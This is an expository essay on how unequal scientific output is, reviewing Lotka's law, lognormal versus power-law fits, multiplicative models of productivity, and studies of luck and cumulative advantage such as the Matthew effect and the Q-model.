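# Heavy-tailed scientific output and the contribution of exceptional researchers

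## What does it mean that scientific output is heavy-tailed?

Most people who publish scientific papers publish only a few, while a small number publish hundreds. Citations, prizes and famous discoveries are similarly concentrated among a few people. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because its upper end, the tail, holds far more extreme values than a normal (bell-shaped) distribution would. Scholars have studied this pattern in science for about a century. If a few people account for much of what science discovers, it matters a lot who they are, what happens to them, and how much even better minds might add. These questions matter much less if those people mostly get credit for results that someone else would have reached a year later. Research on the subject began with counts of papers, which cannot show which of these is true.

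### Lotka's count

The American statistician Alfred Lotka published that count in 1926. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) describes the two lists he used. One was of the chemists in *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907–1916, and the other was of the physicists in Auerbach's *Geschichtstafeln der Physik*, a historical table of contributions to physics. Lotka found that the number of people who had made exactly n contributions was about 1/n² of the number who had made one.

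So for every 100 authors with a single paper, about 25 have two (100 divided by 4), 11 have three (100 divided by 9), 4 have five and 1 has ten. The rule also implies that about 61% of all authors have only one paper, because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to about 1.645, and 1 divided by 1.645 is about 0.61. Lotka observed about 60%.

Decades later, the physicist Clarence Zener reexamined Lotka's data on chemists in *Statistical Theories of Success* (Zener, 1970). The data covered the 6,891 chemists in the index whose names began with A or B. About 58% had one paper, and the most prolific had 346. Up to six papers, the counts lie almost exactly on a power-law line with an exponent of 1.89, compared with Lotka's round figure of 2. Beyond that, the counts fall below the line, which predicts roughly 25 authors with 346 or more papers, while Lotka's list had one.

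The inverse square is therefore a rule of thumb. Black (2004) does not fix the exponent in *Lotka's law*, a dictionary entry for the US standards institute NIST, noting only that it is often nearly 2. Coile wrote to correct investigators who had applied the law to the humanities and to map librarianship, where, by his recalculation, it does not hold.

### Normal, lognormal and power-law distributions

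Three distribution shapes appear often in this literature, and they are easiest to compare when they have the same median. Suppose the median scientist in some field has 10 papers, so half have more and half have fewer.

In a **normal distribution**, values are spread symmetrically around the mean. Adult height is the usual example, and the pattern arises when many small independent influences add up. If scientists' paper counts were normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, about two thirds of scientists would have between 7 and 13 papers, and only about one in 2,300 would have more than 20.

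A quantity has a **lognormal distribution** when its logarithm is normally distributed. This distribution arises when many independent influences multiply. Its spread is a factor to multiply or divide the median by, rather than a distance to add or subtract as in a normal distribution. If the median is 10 papers and the factor is 2, about two thirds of scientists publish between 5 and 20 papers (10 divided by 2 and 10 times 2), and about 95% publish between 2.5 and 40.

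In a **power law**, the share of cases above x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. For example, if every scientist has at least 5 papers and the power is −1, the share with more than x papers is 5/x, so half have more than 10, a quarter more than 20, and an eighth more than 40. Lotka's rule is roughly of this kind, because if the number of people with *exactly* n papers falls as 1/n², the number with n *or more* falls approximately as 1/n.

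| Share of scientists with more than | Normal | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 papers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 papers | 0.04% | 16% | 25% |
| 40 papers | practically none | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| 80 papers | practically none | 0.13% | 6.25% |
| 1,000 papers | practically none | under 1 in 10 billion | 0.5% |

Under a power law, each doubling of the number of papers cuts the remaining group by the same proportion, however high the number. Under the lognormal, each doubling cuts the group by a larger proportion than the last. About one in seven researchers with more than 20 papers has more than 40, but only about one in seventeen of those with more than 40 has more than 80. Both distributions count as heavy-tailed. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) gives the formal condition that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than the exponential $e^{-sx}$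 for every positive s. The normal distribution does not meet this condition.

*Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues, 2026) analysed the careers of 26,876 Brazilian holders of a competitive research fellowship and found that a lognormal fitted their article counts better than a power law or the other candidates tested. The logarithm of each researcher's article count has a fitted mean of 4.22 and a standard deviation of 0.75. This corresponds to a median of about 68 articles and a spread factor of about 2.1, so roughly two thirds of these researchers have between 32 and 144 articles. The sample excludes people with fewer than 10 articles, who made up most of Lotka's list. Some of the disagreement in this field about the distribution's shape comes from studies using different lower cutoffs.

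### The mean, the median and the top tenth

Suppose ten scientists have written 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20 papers. The mean is 4 and the median is 2. Seven of the ten fall below the mean because one person has pulled it up. If that person had written 40 papers, the mean would rise to 6 and the median would stay at 2. A long upper tail generally pulls the mean above the median in this way, so the phrase "the average scientist" can mislead.

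In real data, the mean can be far above the median. Lotka's chemists had a median of 1 paper and, from Zener's figures, a mean of about 3.3. The Brazilian fellows, a far more uniform group, have a median of 68 articles and a mean of about 91. Citations to papers can be even more lopsided. Among 1,046 papers from a Brazilian conference on artificial intelligence, *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports a median of 2 citations and a mean of 6.5, with 27% of all citations going to the top 1% of papers. Three quarters of the papers have 6 citations or fewer, which puts them below the mean.

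In the ten-person example, the top 10% (one scientist) also produces half of the papers, which is close to what researchers find in whole countries. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, cite their earlier finding that the top tenth of Polish scientists produced about half of national output and the top 1% about a tenth. Kwiek had earlier found that the top tenth produced about half of the output across 11 European systems. When the top tenth produces half of the output, its members average five times the overall mean and nine times the mean of everyone else.

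For a pure power law there is a formula for such shares, which appears in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* with wealth as the example. If the number of people at level x falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, the top fraction P holds a share

$$W = P^{(\alpha-2)/(\alpha-1)}$$

of the total. A top tenth with half of everything corresponds to an α of about 2.4. The same α would give the top 1% a quarter of the output, and the Polish figure is only a tenth, so here too a power law overstates the far end. At α = 2, Lotka's value, the exponent in the formula becomes zero and any top group, however tiny, holds everything. That is the mathematics of an infinite mean: the average would keep climbing as one added authors. Real careers escape it because nobody has the time to write a million papers.

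The claim that "the top 10 per cent produce half" also depends on several choices. The Polish data, like Lotka's, include only people who published at least once, and adding scientists who published nothing would make the top tenth's share larger. Kwiek and Roszka count a joint paper in full for each of its authors. They make a new ranking for each six-year period, so the top tenth may change from one period to the next. Ranking people after the fact also raises the top tenth's share somewhat, because it selects those who were lucky. If all scientists were identical and wrote an average of four papers, with the exact number varying by chance (a Poisson distribution), the luckiest tenth would still have about a fifth of the papers. Chance of this simple kind therefore can't fully explain a share of half, but it does make 10% the wrong baseline.

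### Ability, output, recognition and contribution

The discussion so far has been about output, meaning the papers or results that carry a person's name. Output is a different quantity from a person's talent or contribution to science, so findings about output don't by themselves support claims about the other two.

*Ability* is what a person could produce with given resources, while output also depends on the resources they have. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to separate the two with a survey of professors at about 150 US institutions. They asked how much salary each would give up for more research money or for fewer administrative duties. A researcher who can produce more knowledge from a dollar of funding should be willing to give up more salary for it. The median professor would give up 10 cents for each extra dollar. From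 the answers and a model of how researchers divide their time, they estimated each person's productivity, the knowledge produced from a given amount of money and time. Within a major field, they estimated that a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, and after controlling for other differences, the ratio was about 29. Differences in productivity explained about half of the variance in output.

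Those ratios are based on hypothetical choices and on what researchers believe about themselves, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat them as plausible upper bounds. Productivity in this sense is also not the same as inborn ability, since the estimates cannot separate fixed talent from advantages accumulated over a career.

*Recognition* is the credit that others give through citations, prizes and positions. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists get disproportionately large credit for their work, and little-known scientists too little for comparable work. If so, recognition can be more unequal than the work behind it. Measures of output often mix work with recognition. Kwiek and Roszka weight each paper by its journal's prestige when they rank scientists, and then find that their top performers place a larger share of papers in prestigious journals (34% against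 19% in agricultural science in 2016–2021). Some of that gap follows from the weighting. Counting papers without weights is also imprecise, since a paper can be large or small, and Bertolotti and colleagues quote the economists Adams and Griliches, who called it "an elastic yardstick of scientific achievement".

*Counterfactual contribution* is what science would lack, or would have received later, if the person had never worked in it. It has four parts:

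$$C = O - R + S - D$$

O is the scientist's own output. R is the part of it that others would have found anyway. S is spillovers, the extra work others do because of the scientist's ideas, training, criticism or equipment. D is the work others would have done if the scientist's presence had not discouraged them, for instance because newcomers stayed out of a field the scientist dominated.

An invented example shows how much a scientist's contribution, C, can differ from their output, O. A prolific scientist publishes 20 results, of which others would have found 15. The scientist also helps colleagues produce 4 more results but discourages rivals, who abandon 3, so the contribution is 20 − 15 + 4 − 3 = 6. A less visible colleague publishes 8 results on problems that few others are working on, so others would have found only 2. This colleague also helps students produce 5 more and discourages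 nobody, so the contribution is 8 − 2 + 5 − 0 = 11. The colleague contributes more, but the publication record shows only the 20 and the 8.

R, the part of a scientist's work that others would have produced anyway, depends on the period considered. If someone else would have made a discovery three years later, R is zero over two years and the whole discovery over ten, and the original discoverer's contribution is that the world could use it three years earlier. A group's contribution is also not the sum of its members' individual contributions. When two people independently reach the same result in the same month, science would lose almost nothing without one of them but may lose a great deal without both.

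A heavy tail in output therefore does not by itself establish a heavy tail in contribution. The most productive people may work in the most competitive areas, in which case R offsets much of their lead. Or their spillovers may be so large that output understates their contribution.

### How to isolate cause

R, S and D all depend on what would have happened in different circumstances, and correlations are a poor guide to that. Prolific scientists have many coauthors. Among the Brazilian fellows, 1% more publications goes with about 1.3% more distinct coauthors. Collaborators may make people productive, or productive people may attract collaborators. Frota and colleagues favour the second explanation because the number of coauthors varies in a regular way among researchers with equal publication counts, while publication counts vary irregularly among researchers with equal numbers of coauthors.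 But they infer this from patterns in career totals, with no intervention and no information about which came first, and in most fields outside the laboratory sciences their test could not distinguish the two directions. The test also doesn't estimate how much a colleague's output would change if a prolific coauthor vanished.

Difference-in-differences comes closer. A researcher takes a group affected by an event and a similar group that wasn't, measures the change in each over the same years, and subtracts one change from the other. Suppose the coauthors of a scientist who died went from 5 papers a year to 4.4, while comparable coauthors of a living scientist went from 5 to 5.2. The estimated effect of the death is a loss of 0.8 papers a year, which is the drop of 0.6 plus the gain of 0.2 expected without the death. This estimate is valid only if both groups' output would have changed by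 the same amount without the event, which researchers usually check by comparing the groups' trends in the years before it.

Ordinary departures are poorly suited to this purpose because the departure and the colleagues' falling output may have a common cause. Scientists leave departments that are already in decline, or retire when their line of work has stopped producing results. The timing of an unexpected death, or of a dismissal on grounds of ancestry or politics, has little to do with how the colleagues' research was going. Coauthors' output afterwards therefore gives evidence on S, and the arrival of outsiders in the field gives evidence on D. R is harder to study this way because the lost scientist's earlier results stay in the journals for everyone to use. Expulsions are also harder to interpret because they tend to remove many people at once, amid upheavals that may affect the colleagues'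 work directly.

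## How unequal is the output of working scientists?

Lotka's lists included many people who wrote one paper and then did something else for a living. His count therefore mixes differences among working scientists with the difference between them and people who only briefly did research. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist William Shockley avoided much of this problem by comparing staff at the same laboratory.

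### Colleagues in the same laboratory

Shockley searched a publication index for papers from 1950–53 by about 160 staff members at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and found none for about half of them. Some had probably written classified reports, so having no indexed papers doesn't mean that someone did no work. Secrecy was less of a problem at Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York State that did mostly open research. Shockley found that the highest 5% of the staff there published at 40 times the rate of the lowest 10%.

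Shockley ruled out both joint authorship and age as the cause of this gap, and its size makes his conclusion plausible. Senior people may put their names on papers that others mostly wrote, but for joint authorship to produce the gap alone, the papers of the most prolific staff would need about 40 times as many authors as those of the least prolific. Older staff may publish more because they have had longer to get established, but the Los Alamos counts cover the same four years for everyone, so a longer career doesn't add to anyone's total. To explain the gap, age would have to change people's publication rate enormously.

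Shockley thought that publication rates followed a lognormal distribution, which he explained by several factors multiplying together. But his data don't establish the distribution's shape. Zener, who proposed his own formula for such distributions, noted that Shockley's samples were too small to show decisively whether his formula fitted better than a lognormal or a power law. A lognormal also cannot include people with zero output, because zero has no logarithm. To fit the half of Los Alamos scientists who published nothing in four years, one has to assume that they had a low but nonzero underlying rate of publication.

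### Whole countries

Shockley's two laboratories in the 1950s were unusual. For national systems, the usual summary is that a tenth of the scientists produce half of the papers, as already seen in Poland and elsewhere in Europe. Kwiek and Roszka (2026) call this the "10/50 rule" in *Success in Science*, though they only restate their earlier counts. The Polish shares barely changed over three decades.

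The Polish figure for the top 1%, about a tenth of all output, gets less attention than the 10/50 rule but is at least as informative. If 100 scientists fit both figures and wrote 1,000 papers between them, the most prolific would write 100. The next nine would write 400, or about 44 each, and the other ninety would write 500, or between five and six each. The top scientist would therefore write a little over twice as many papers as each of the next nine, on average, and they would write about eight times as many as each of the other ninety. Most of the top tenth's output would come from the fairly broad group of productive scientists below the very top.

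Publication counts depend heavily on which journals they include. Kwiek and Roszka cite Kwiek's earlier study of six leading higher education journals, in which about 80% of authors published just one paper over 20 years and only 3.3% published five or more. Lotka's rule would predict about 61% and 13%. These authors presumably also wrote for other journals, which the study did not count. Across Polish science, Kwiek and Roszka found that top performers differ from their colleagues almost entirely in how much they publish in the most prestigious journals, and hardly at all in how much they publish in middle- and lower-ranked ones.

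### What professors would pay for a bigger budget

Paper counts also ignore how much money and time each scientist had. Bertolotti and colleagues tried to address this by surveying American professors, which let them estimate productivity without measuring the knowledge produced.

They introduce the idea with an ordinary producer. Suppose a firm turns each unit of some input into α units of output, and sells each unit of output at a price p. It buys X units of input, at a total cost of $X^c$, where c is greater than 1, so each further unit costs more than the last. An experimenter then offers it one extra unit from outside the market. The most the firm should pay, its willingness to pay (WTP), is the amount that leaves its profit unchanged:

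$$\max_X\,[p\alpha X - X^c] = \max_X\,[p\alpha (X+1) - X^c - \text{WTP}]$$

The extra unit brings in pα whatever X is, so it doesn't change how much the firm buys in the market. Everything else cancels, which leaves WTP = pα, or α = WTP/p. If output sells for $100, a firm that would pay $50 for the extra unit has a productivity of 0.5, and one that would pay $500 has a productivity of 5. We can calculate this without observing what either firm made or what it normally pays for inputs.

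Productivity is harder to infer for professors, because they don't sell knowledge at a market price and because a professor with a large grant may not want much more money, however productive she is. Bertolotti and colleagues therefore asked about each person's salary, research funds and working hours as well as the hypothetical trades. They then built a model in which a professor cares about salary, leisure and the knowledge she produces, and divides her time among raising funds, doing research and not working. Her output depends on funding and research time, and doubling both doubles the output. Professors in the model differ in how much their work relies on funding as opposed to time, and in productivity, which multiplies the output they get from a given combination of funding and time. Bertolotti and colleagues used the model to estimate each professor's productivity from her answers,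 given the resources she already had.

The median professor would give up $68 of salary to avoid one hour of administrative duties. The model accounts for 82–96% of the variation in the professors' answers. The resulting productivity estimates rise with publications, citations and grants, which is some evidence that the answers reflect more than optimism. The ratio of 90th to 10th percentile productivity falls from about 52 within major fields to about 29 within narrower fields with controls, which suggests that a good part of the larger figure reflects differences in the kind of work people do.

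If the 40-fold gap at Brookhaven is between the 10th and 95th percentiles and the distribution is lognormal, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th is about 25. The same calculation for the Brazilian fellows, using the spread that Frota and colleagues fitted, gives only about 7. One would expect a smaller gap in such a selected group. The ratios of 25 and 29 may be close by coincidence, since Shockley counted papers and Bertolotti and colleagues estimated something else.

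The survey's main weakness is that it measures what professors believe they can do. The ratios would be unaffected if everyone overestimated their productivity by half, but if researchers at the top believe they are twice as productive as they are, and those at the bottom half as productive, the true ratio would be 13, not 52. The trades were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when their own salary is at stake. Preferences differ too, and a professor who cares unusually little about money will offer a lot of salary for a bigger budget. The model accounts for some of these differences, but any it misses end up in the productivity estimates. For these reasons, Bertolotti and colleagues call their figures plausible upper bounds.

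Even if a researcher's belief about her own productivity is accurate, it doesn't show where that productivity comes from. A professor may be right that she could do a lot with another $100,000, but this may be because she has a well-run laboratory with excellent students.

Productivity differences matter for policy because the larger they are, the more science could gain by moving money and time to the researchers who use them best. In the model, more productive researchers already tend to have more of both, but the relationship is loose. The best allocation would raise total output by about 160%, roughly what a 40% increase in funding would achieve with the current allocation. This gain would be smaller if productivity differences are smaller than the survey suggests.

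### Lognormal or power law?

None of these figures shows how far the upper tail extends. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued that the tail follows a power law, using data on 490,185 researchers in 54 fields who had published at least one article in one of their field's five leading journals between January 2000 and June 2009. In every field, a power law fitted the number of such articles per person better than a normal distribution did. In agriculture, for example, a normal distribution would put about 35 of the 25,006 researchers above 9.5 articles, but 460 had ten or more.

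This is overwhelming evidence against the normal distribution, but that distribution was very implausible to begin with. The agricultural authors had a mean of 1.91 articles and a standard deviation of 2.54, and a normal curve with those values would give more than a fifth of them a negative number of articles. O'Boyle and Aguinis didn't test the lognormal, which is the serious alternative. They also counted only articles in five journals per field, which leaves out some of most people's work, as in the higher-education example.

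In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley later ran a stricter test on data that included the same 54 research fields. They compared seven distributions, two at a time, in each of 229 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians, athletes and other workers. For each pair, they calculated which distribution made the data more probable, and rejected the other if the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The pure power law was the best description of only 5 of the 229 samples.

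In half of the samples, a power law with an exponential cutoff fit best. This is a power law multiplied by $e^{-\lambda x}$, where x is an author's number of papers. The curve looks like a power law among ordinary authors and then drops steeply among the most prolific. With λ = 0.01, the cutoff reduces the power law's value by about 10% at 10 papers, 63% at 100, and more than 99.99% at 1,000.

The evidence that scientists' output follows a power law with a cutoff is weaker than the headline result suggests. In 41 of the 54 research fields, comparisons of fit left two or more candidate distributions. Of the other 13, the lognormal fit nine best, including mathematics, statistics and genetics. The power law with a cutoff fit three best, and the pure power law one. Joo and colleagues then broke ties with rules that favour simpler distributions. One rule favours distributions with a narrower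 range of possible shapes. It classes the lognormal as flexible and the power law with a cutoff as inflexible, so a tie between them automatically goes to the power law with a cutoff. After the tie-breaks, the power law with a cutoff was selected for 34 of the 54 fields.

Joo and colleagues defend the rules with simulated data, in which the full procedure picked the right distribution 91% of the time, compared with 58% without the last rule. That defence is reasonable if one of the seven distributions is exactly right, but real publication records may not follow any of them. I would not put much weight on a field that changes from "undecided" to a definite answer because of a preference for simplicity. The finding that a pure power law rarely describes scientists' output best does hold up.

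Zener had reached a similar conclusion about Lotka's chemists decades earlier. He counted only papers beyond each chemist's first, because everyone on the list had at least one. The lognormal he tried in place of the power law also predicted too many very prolific authors. The data did fit a product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between zero and a fixed maximum. Each factor averages half its maximum, so the product of n factors averages $1/2^n$ of the highest possible output. The most prolific chemist had 345 additional papers, about 149 times the mean of 2.32. Seven factors would allow only 128 times the mean and eight allow 256, so Zener chose eight. This makes the highest possible output about 600 additional papers in the decade.

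The resulting curve follows the data closely over the whole range. But Zener chose the number of factors, eight, from a single author's record, and he guessed what they are (curiosity, drive, technical help and so on). As the number of factors grows, his distribution approaches a lognormal, so the practical difference is that his has an upper limit.

### Why the top 0.1% matters most

The choice between a power law and a lognormal distribution matters a great deal for the most productive few scientists but hardly at all for a typical one. If 10,000 scientists have written 100,000 papers, and the top tenth wrote half of them, either distribution can match those figures.

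The power law needs an exponent α of about 2.43, and the formula given earlier then yields the share of any smaller group. For a lognormal, the share of the top fraction P is

$$W = \Phi(\sigma - z_P)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output, and $z_P$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top fraction P of a normal distribution begins. Φ(x) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is one half. For the top tenth $z_P$ is 1.28, so σ must be 1.28 for the top tenth to produce half the output.

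| Group | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 (10%) | 50,000 papers, 50 each | 50,000 papers, 50 each |
| Top 100 (1%) | 14,800 papers, 148 each | 25,000 papers, 250 each |
| Top 10 (0.1%) | 3,500 papers, 350 each | 12,500 papers, 1,250 each |

If the ten most prolific people had never worked in science, their country would have 3.5% fewer papers under the lognormal and 12.5% fewer under the power law, not counting any effect on their colleagues. The two distributions are hard to tell apart further down, where the scientist ranked 100th has about 87 papers under the lognormal and 75 under the power law. The dispute is hard to settle because the distributions differ most at the very top, where there are the fewest people. O'Boyle and Aguinis's data include 3,048 economics authors, for example, so the top 0.1% in that field is about three people.

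The Polish figures point to a thin tail. The top 1% of scientists there account for a smaller share of output than the 15% that even the lognormal predicts, so the lognormal seems to overstate the share of the most prolific group, as it did for Lotka's chemists.

Bertolotti and colleagues, however, found that the upper tail of their productivity estimates behaves like a power law. The two results can both be right. Working hours limit how many papers a person can write, but they don't limit productivity in the same way when it is defined, as it is here, as output for a given amount of money and time. If this explains the difference, paper counts understate how far ahead the best researchers are. But the estimates at that extreme depend on how a few very confident professors answered hypothetical questions.

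## Do the differences come from ability, luck or accumulated advantage?

Researchers in the same narrow field seem to differ in productivity by a factor of up to about 30, yet nobody reads or calculates 30 times as fast as a colleague. Modest differences in ability may multiply, some people's projects may happen to turn out well, or early success may bring money and attention that make later success easier. The cause matters because if a scientist's lead comes from ability, science loses that lead when the scientist leaves. But if it comes from a grant that could as easily have gone to the next applicant, that applicant might have done about as well.

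### Eight steps to a paper

Shockley attributed the gaps in output at his laboratories to the number of steps needed to publish a paper. A scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, make use of criticism, submit the paper to a journal, and persist in making any changes the journal wants. Failure at any one step means no paper, so Shockley multiplied the eight abilities instead of adding them.

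A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight steps is then about 26 times as productive ($1.5^8$). A 25% advantage at each step would multiply output by about six, and a 10% advantage would roughly double it.

A scientist can be far more productive than the median without being unusually good at every step. Suppose that ability at each step follows a lognormal distribution with a spread factor of 1.5, and that ability at one step is independent of ability at the others. About one scientist in six is then at least 1.5 times as good as the median at any given step, but only about one in 2.5 million is that good at all eight. Yet about one in 430 is at least 26 times as productive as the median, mostly through exceptional strength at some steps and ordinary competence at the rest. The spread factor for total output is about 3.1, close to the 3.5 that Shockley's Brookhaven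 figures imply. If people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others, even smaller differences at each step would produce the same spread in output.

Shockley didn't measure any of the eight abilities, though, so he showed only that ability *could* produce gaps of this size. Some steps also depend on more than ability, since a supervisor may supply the good problem and a grant may pay for the time to work on it.

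In Shockley's version, the product of the factors has no upper limit. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, kept the multiplication but gave every factor a ceiling, as he did for Lotka's chemists. With three factors, the highest possible output is eight times the average. At Los Alamos, 161 staff had published 258 papers in four years, or 1.6 each, so the ceiling is about 13 papers. Once the number of factors is set at three, the curve has no adjustable parameters left, and it follows the Los Alamos counts closely.

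The model limits the best researcher to eight times the average only because it uses three factors. With three, the top tenth of staff would write about 38% of the papers. In whole countries the top tenth writes half, and matching that takes four or five factors, which raises the limit to 16 or 32 times the average. For Lotka's chemists, Zener himself later needed eight factors, which raises it to 256 times. The number of factors needed seems to depend on how varied the group is. Zener was pleased to get three because he had long told students that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, but he didn't measure any of these qualities.

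### Success that breeds success

In 1968 Merton described what he called the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have receive more. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, distinguish two ways that fame helps a scientist in his account. Readers may think more highly of the same paper when a famous person wrote it, which increases recognition but not output. Fame also attracts funding, good students and posts at well-equipped universities, with which a scientist can do better work, so real output rises too. Merton's illustration was the French Academy, which has 40 seats. Whoever would have taken a 41st may be almost as good as the members but gets none of the standing, and the gap between them can then widen.

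In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price published a mathematical model of cumulative advantage. In it, a paper attracts new citations at a rate proportional to the number it already has plus a small allowance, which lets a paper with none get started. If two papers of identical quality each have an allowance of one and receive 100 citations between them under this rule, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely. In about half of all cases, one paper ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other, only because it happened to get more of the first few.

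Results can be very unequal even when people have equal ability. But ability and accumulated advantage would both make the same people succeed repeatedly, so a record of repeated success can't show which one produced it. Telling them apart requires a case where two people were otherwise alike but only one succeeded.

#### A prestigious appointment and the papers already in print

Azoulay and colleagues found such a case in the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American foundation that appoints established life scientists as investigators and gives them big research budgets. The appointment may well improve a scientist's later papers, but it can't improve those already in print. If the earlier papers are then cited more often, the cause should be the new prestige.

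They compared 424 investigators appointed between 1984 and 2003 with 2,375 scientists who had won well-known prizes early in their careers. For each paper an investigator had published before the appointment, they looked for a matching paper by one of the prize winners. The two papers had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, and list the investigator and the prize winner in the same position. They also had to have gathered citations in nearly the same pattern up to the appointment. Matches were found for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

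Across all the pairs, citations to the investigators' papers rose slightly after the appointment and then slipped back. Papers published in the year just before the appointment received 24 more citations over the next ten years than their twins, which averaged 68. Papers that were two years old at the time showed no boost, and neither did older papers taken together. Among the most recent papers, the boost was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and larger for younger and less eminent investigators, which makes sense if readers rely on an author's name when they have little other information.

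Azoulay and colleagues call the boost relatively small because it moves a typical paper only from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. An extra 35% doesn't seem so small, but it may not all come from prestige. The effect appears in papers less than a year old, which have hardly any citation history to match on, so the comparison is weakest for them. The selection committee may have noticed that some of these papers were better than their first few citations suggested.

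The result depends heavily on the method. When Azoulay and colleagues instead compared papers written *after* the appointment, matching only on the scientists' past success and a few basic features of the papers, the investigators' papers received about 12% more citations. Requiring both papers to come from the same journal removed more than a third of that difference. Studies that compare famous and obscure scientists without looking at individual papers probably attribute some of the effect of better work to prestige.

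#### Just above and just below the line

The other way advantage can accumulate is through funding. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) tested this using grants of up to €250,000 that the Dutch research council awards to recent PhDs. The council scores the applications and funds everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have nearly identical scores, so which of them get funded is close to random. Comparing these two groups is called a regression discontinuity design.

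Winning the grant made a large difference to researchers' later careers. Of those who narrowly won it, 26% later won the council's larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly missed it. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. Their chance of becoming a full professor was 28%, compared with 19% for the narrow losers.

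Part of the gap arose because narrow losers were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. Only 40% of them ever did, compared with 59% of narrow winners, and departures from academia or the country don't explain the difference. About 10% of the narrow losers won the grant, or one in four of those who applied. If they had applied as often as the winners and kept that success rate, about 15% would have won. Discouragement, or a lack of means to prepare another bid, therefore accounts for perhaps a third to a half of the gap.

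The Dutch effect may be unusually large. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication not yet revised after peer review, covers 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Near the cutoff, 20% of funded applicants and 18% of unfunded ones later won another grant, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all applicants, early funding again made people more likely to apply for later grants, but it didn't reliably raise their review scores.

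In the Dutch data, Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index (the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each), either before the grant or after it. The winners gained money and posts without a visible gain in research. Perhaps the losers found other support, or the grant was too small to matter in fields where equipment is expensive. But for funding to create a accumulating advantage in output, money has to lead to more research and that research has to attract more money, and the first link seems to be weak here.

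Neither test finds an advantage close to 26-fold. A 35% edge would have to compound about 11 times to become that large. But both studies compare people who had already come far, and larger advantages may arise earlier, for instance when only one of two equally good students joins a strong laboratory.

### The random-impact rule

If a scientist's advantage grows over time because fame brings readers and resources, or if scientists get better with practice, their most successful paper should tend to come late in their career. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, using the careers of 2,887 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals. They measured a paper's success by the citations it received in its first ten years. Whether citations are a good measure is a separate problem.

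Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he did late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

Most physicists publish their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first. Sinatra and colleagues randomly shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers, keeping the publication dates fixed, and found that the top papers were distributed over careers in the same way as before. Top papers are rarer after 20 years partly because the sample includes careers that lasted little longer than that. Otherwise, their timing depends only on how many papers people publish each year, with each of a person's papers equally likely to be the most cited.

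The random order of successes seems to count against cumulative advantage, at least for citations per paper. It isn't conclusive, because reputation could rise with age while originality falls, and the two effects might cancel out. An advantage fixed before the first paper, such as a doctorate from a famous department, would also leave the order random.

### Impact = Q × p

Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which success falls at random between careers as well as within them. Every paper draws its citations from one common distribution, so people differ only in how many papers they write. The model reproduces the random-impact rule but doesn't account for some physicists' papers consistently doing better than others'. Among people who had each written about 100 papers, some had hardly any that drew much notice and others had dozens.

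They therefore gave each scientist a constant, Q:

$$c = Q \times p$$

Here c is a paper's citations after ten years and p is the potential of the project, which Sinatra and colleagues treat as luck. Everyone draws p from the same lognormal distribution, whatever their Q. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log c = \log Q + \log p$$

To estimate a scientist's Q, one averages the natural logarithms of her papers' citations, subtracts the average of log p (0.92 in these data), and takes the exponential of the result. A physicist whose typical paper gets 25 citations has a Q of about 10, and one whose typical paper gets just under 4 has a Q of 1.5. Because the method averages logarithms, one very highly cited paper has little effect on the estimate. Only ratios of Q are meaningful, since doubling everyone's Q and halving every p would give the same citations.

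Among the physicists, log Q has a variance of 0.21 and log p a variance of 0.93. The two are independent in the model, so their variances add up to 1.14. Q therefore explains about 18% (0.21/1.14) of the variance in the logarithm of one paper's citations, and luck, represented by p, explains the other 82%.

The standard deviation of log Q is the square root of 0.21, or about 0.46. A physicist three standard deviations above the mean, about one in 740, therefore gets about 4 times as many citations ($e^{3 \times 0.46}$) as a typical physicist for a project of the same potential. The standard deviation of log p is about 0.96, so a project three standard deviations above the mean gets about 18 times as many citations as a typical project by the same physicist.

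That holds for one paper, but a career contains many, and good and bad luck largely cancel when we average over them. Over N papers, the variance that luck contributes to a scientist's average log citations falls to 0.93/N, while the contribution of Q stays at 0.21. Q's share is then

$$\frac{0.21}{0.21 + 0.93/N}$$

which passes one half at the fifth paper. With 20 papers it is 82%, and with 100 it is 96%. So the statements "citations are mostly luck" and "citations mostly reflect the scientist" can both be right, the first about papers and the second about careers.

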